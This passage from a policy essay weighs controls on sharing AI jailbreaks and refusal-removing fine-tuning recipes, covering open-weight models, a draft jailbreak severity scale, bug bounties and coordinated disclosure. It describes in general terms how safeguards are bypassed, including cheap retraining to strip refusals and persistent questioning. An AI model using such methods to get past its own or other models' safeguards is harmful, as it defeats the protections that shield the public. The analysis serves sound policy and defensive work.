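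For a hosted model, a control on sharing a jailbreak helps mainly until the developer fixes it. The developer has to know about the jailbreak to fix it, so a control that discouraged researchers from reporting would delay the fix and give attackers who had found the same jailbreak more time to use it.

### Recipes for downloaded models

Nobody can repair every downloaded copy of an open-weight model, and the West Point researchers estimate that removing a large model's refusals can cost under $200. If a control on sharing recipes worked perfectly, an attacker would have to spend that sum and put in some technical effort, or download a model from which someone else had already removed the refusals.

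Many attackers might not need to retrain a model. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* tested eight open-weight models and found that persistent questioning often defeated their safeguards. An attacker running such a model privately can keep asking indefinitely without the developer noticing.

Developers can try to make retraining less useful by removing dangerous material from a model's initial training data. The model then has less dangerous knowledge to reveal, whether or not it refuses. In October 2026 AISI reported that this kind of filtering was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Protein models differ from chatbots, so the result is only indirect evidence about the recipes that remove refusals.

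Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data, even imperfectly, would change what a fine-tuning recipe has to contain. If a model has learned how to make a toxin but is trained not to explain it, the recipe only has to remove the refusal. Whoever retrains a filtered model must also supply the missing information. Good data on making a toxin is much harder to collect than examples of a chatbot complying with requests. If that data is not public, sending it abroad may already require a licence.

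In Case C, where someone privately sends a fine-tuning package abroad, how much a control would achieve depends on what the package contains. If it only removes refusals, it saves the recipient a little money and some work. If it contains non-public data from a weapons laboratory, the recipient may have no other way to get the same result, so stopping the transfer could prevent harm.

### Foreign models and Khawam's chokepoints

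An American control also achieves less if an attacker can use a capable model from abroad. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) cites evidence that US controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek built highly competitive open-weight models, and more efficient methods let developers do more with limited computing power. An article in Just Security argues that export controls may gain time but are unlikely to succeed when open-weight releases and fine-tuning communities spread new techniques worldwide.

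The best open models do not yet match the best closed ones, so controls on sharing may still be able to delay harm. Writers at Lawfare thought in 2026 that open-weight models would soon be capable of the kind of hacking that OpenAI's models had carried out in an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The OpenAI models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased one. When open models reach that level, a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol will give an attacker much less than it did when the model was new.

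Cody argues that the June order against Anthropic achieved little because GPT-5.5 remained available. AISI had tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The model completed the attack in one of ten attempts. An earlier Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, had completed it more often. Cody treats the two models as broadly equal in capability, but the difference in success rate would matter to an attacker. A less reliable alternative can therefore weaken the case for a control without removing it.

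Cody's argument about files is more convincing. Restrictions on chip-making machines have slowed China because the machines are heavy and few companies make them, whereas anyone can send a model in seconds. A recipe is even easier to send because it is usually far smaller than the model.

In his September 2026 article on open-weight models, Khawam accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. So the chokepoints he has in mind must be places where a government can stop or slow something before it spreads.

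The clearest point for control is probably before publication, when the developer can still decide not to release the weights. Officials could then require a test of whether cheap retraining would make the model dangerous, and ask for changes that can't be made after release. But export law currently gives them little basis for doing so, because posting unclassified technology generally ends control under the EAR.

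Hardware is another possible chokepoint. A small model can run on a personal computer, but the largest ones need expensive servers, and training a new model takes many more. The rule that BIS issued in November 2026 on remote access to advanced chips would slow a foreign company training a large model much more than an individual removing the refusals from one.

Some open-weight developers also depend on paying customers. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Chinese developers give away their weights and sell the products and services around them. A government can impose conditions, such as filters or customer checks, on companies that sell those services in its territory, without having to find and license every recipe. It can do little about someone who has already downloaded the model and never buys anything.

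### Anthropic's severity scale

If controls are worthwhile only for jailbreaks that add something to what attackers already have, officials need a way to identify them. The draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return could help, although the company designed it for communication between developers and governments, not for licensing. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

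- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- breadth, or how many different attack tasks the same technique works on
- ease of weaponisation, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can obtain the technique

The assessor adds the scores to get one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise the assessor may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Reasons for raising it include the lack of a quick fix and a single output dangerous enough to need a response by itself.

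Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have scored high on capability gain because it gave attackers something new. The same finding today would score zero because every scanner now detects the flaw.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two more of Anthropic's examples, from opposite ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many attack tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless exercise in SQL injection, a common way of attacking databases, is rated CJS-0 because it comes from ordinary tutorials.

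### Two invented jailbreaks and a legal threshold

Suppose a penetration tester finds a prompt that makes a hosted model discover serious flaws of many kinds in widely used software. No other available model can find these flaws, and the prompt normally works on the first or second try. At first she tells only the developer, but later she posts the prompt. Meanwhile a student posts a prompt that makes the same model find one well-known flaw, which free scanners already detect. Anthropic's scale would treat them roughly as follows:

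| | Tester's prompt, known only to the developer | Tester's prompt after she posts it | Student's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Highest | Highest | Zero |
| Breadth | High | High | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponisation | High | High | Not scored |
| Discoverability | Zero | Highest | Not scored |
| Result | Lower total | Probably CJS-4 | CJS-0 |

A law that applied at CJS-3 and above would not apply to the student, which is sensible. The tester's case is harder because posting the prompt raises its score. An official deciding whether she may post it should score it as if it were already public. Otherwise the prompt would score lower because she had kept it private, and the score would leave out the danger of posting it.

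The scale also leaves out who receives the jailbreak. If the tester secretly sold her prompt to a foreign intelligence agency, few other people could obtain it, so its discoverability might remain low. An export control official would consider that sale far more serious than an email to a bank. A workable rule would need to be based on the recipient as well as the score.

Wider availability of the capability has the opposite effect to publishing the prompt. If a foreign open-weight model became able to find the same flaws without a jailbreak, the tester's prompt would fall to CJS-0 at its next assessment. The lower rating makes sense for policy, because restricting her prompt would no longer deny attackers much. But someone wanting to share a jailbreak would have to know what every competing model and security tool could do that week. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading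 developers, acknowledges in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that fixed thresholds are inherently difficult because an advanced capability may later become commonplace in defence.

An assessor's freedom to raise a score is useful when a company is deciding what to repair first, but in a licensing law it would face the same objection to official discretion that succeeded before the *Bernstein* panel. The scale also covers only hacking, so officials would need another one for biological or chemical weapons.

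CNAS proposes four axes of its own: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. The main difference is depth, which measures whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or a multi-step agent task. Depth is worth adding because a jailbreak that fails after one answer is not much use for a long attack. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and authorise public disclosure. CNAS doesn't explain what would happen to a researcher who published without authorisation.

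Government assessors would have more credibility than developers grading jailbreaks of their own products. A developer might understate a jailbreak's severity to avoid a recall, or overstate it to justify restricting a critic. Resilient Cyber raises this conflict of interest and prefers an independent standards body. Its author helped found a competing scoring project at one such body, OWASP, but the concern is still reasonable.

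Resilient Cyber also warns against relying on severity alone. Anthropic modelled its scale on CVSS, a scoring system for software flaws that US agencies long used to set repair deadlines. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that approach, because CVSS scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. Similarly, a single score for a jailbreak prompt would not show that the prompt is much more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot.

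### Bug bounties and coordinated disclosure

Developers can limit the spread of jailbreaks without a new law by paying the people who find them. In 2024 Anthropic gave invited researchers access to a safeguard system it had not yet deployed and offered them up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. A developer can also make confidentiality a condition of taking part or getting paid. Researchers choose whether to accept, and the developer gets the prompt in time to repair the model.

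However, the payment has to be large enough to make the work worthwhile. The 2024 maximum of $15,000 is only slightly more than the $14,000 that FAR.AI considered the minimum cost of a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The figures come from different years and safeguards, but a researcher would have little reason to spend $14,000 for a chance at $15,000. As models become harder to break, bounties will probably have to rise, especially if criminals or governments also want to buy jailbreaks.

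Keeping a jailbreak confidential is most useful before the developer fixes the weakness it exploits. If it stays confidential indefinitely, other developers may never learn that their models have the same weakness, and outside researchers can't check whether the fix works. A bounty agreement could avoid this by letting the researcher who found the jailbreak tell other affected developers at once and publish after an agreed period.

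Security researchers already do something similar when they wait for a flaw to be fixed before publishing it, a practice known as coordinated disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* supports researchers' right to publish the vulnerabilities they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. Anthropic also promises never to restrict reports of similar vulnerabilities in other companies' services, which would be particularly useful for jailbreaks that work on more than one model.

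Coordinated disclosure suits a hosted model because researchers can wait to publish until the developer has fixed the flaw. With an open-weight model, most copies may never be safe. The researcher in Case B could still warn the developer and the companies hosting the model before posting the attack code, so they could add filters. Waiting longer than that would protect people from attackers who couldn't find the method themselves, but it would also delay research on a more resistant model.

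Voluntary arrangements don't influence people who would rather get attention or sell a prompt than collect a bounty. The person in Case A may enjoy posting the prompt, and the company in Case D earns money by selling its prompts.

### The cryptographic methods withheld in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI also chose to withhold details of their own discoveries. On 5 December 2026 they announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say they promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

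Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The weaknesses the companies withheld in December concern cryptography that people now depend on, so publishing the methods could have helped attackers before anyone had time to respond.

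Secrecy gives organisations time to move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of standards designed to resist quantum computers. The new standards rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own moves forward to the first half of 2027. Neither company regards the weaknesses as an immediate threat to the public, but an attacker with the methods would have more time to improve them before the old systems disappeared.

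How long secrecy helps depends on how soon someone else makes the same discovery. Two companies had each already made it, and they acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies didn't publish the dates of their discoveries, so outsiders can't use the gap between them to make a rough estimate of how long the secret might last.

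Secrecy also left the people responsible for other systems guessing. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or explained how serious the damage was. Without those details, speculation grew increasingly dire, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the week's conflicting warnings also unsettled markets.

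The companies were probably right to withhold the methods, since a bank can adopt the new standards without knowing how to attack the old ones. The case for concealing which standards are affected is less clear. Naming them would help administrators decide which systems to replace first, but would also show attackers where to look for weaknesses.

A jailbreak of a hosted model is even better suited to temporary secrecy, because the developer can fix the weakness without involving the public. People running an open-weight model have no equivalent of the new standards to move to. They may need the prompt to test whether their filters block it, so withholding it could put them at a disadvantage to attackers who find it independently.

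The two companies are also strengthening their models' safeguards against helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If a publicly available model became capable of repeating the December discoveries, people could use a jailbreak to get past those safeguards and work out what the companies had withheld.
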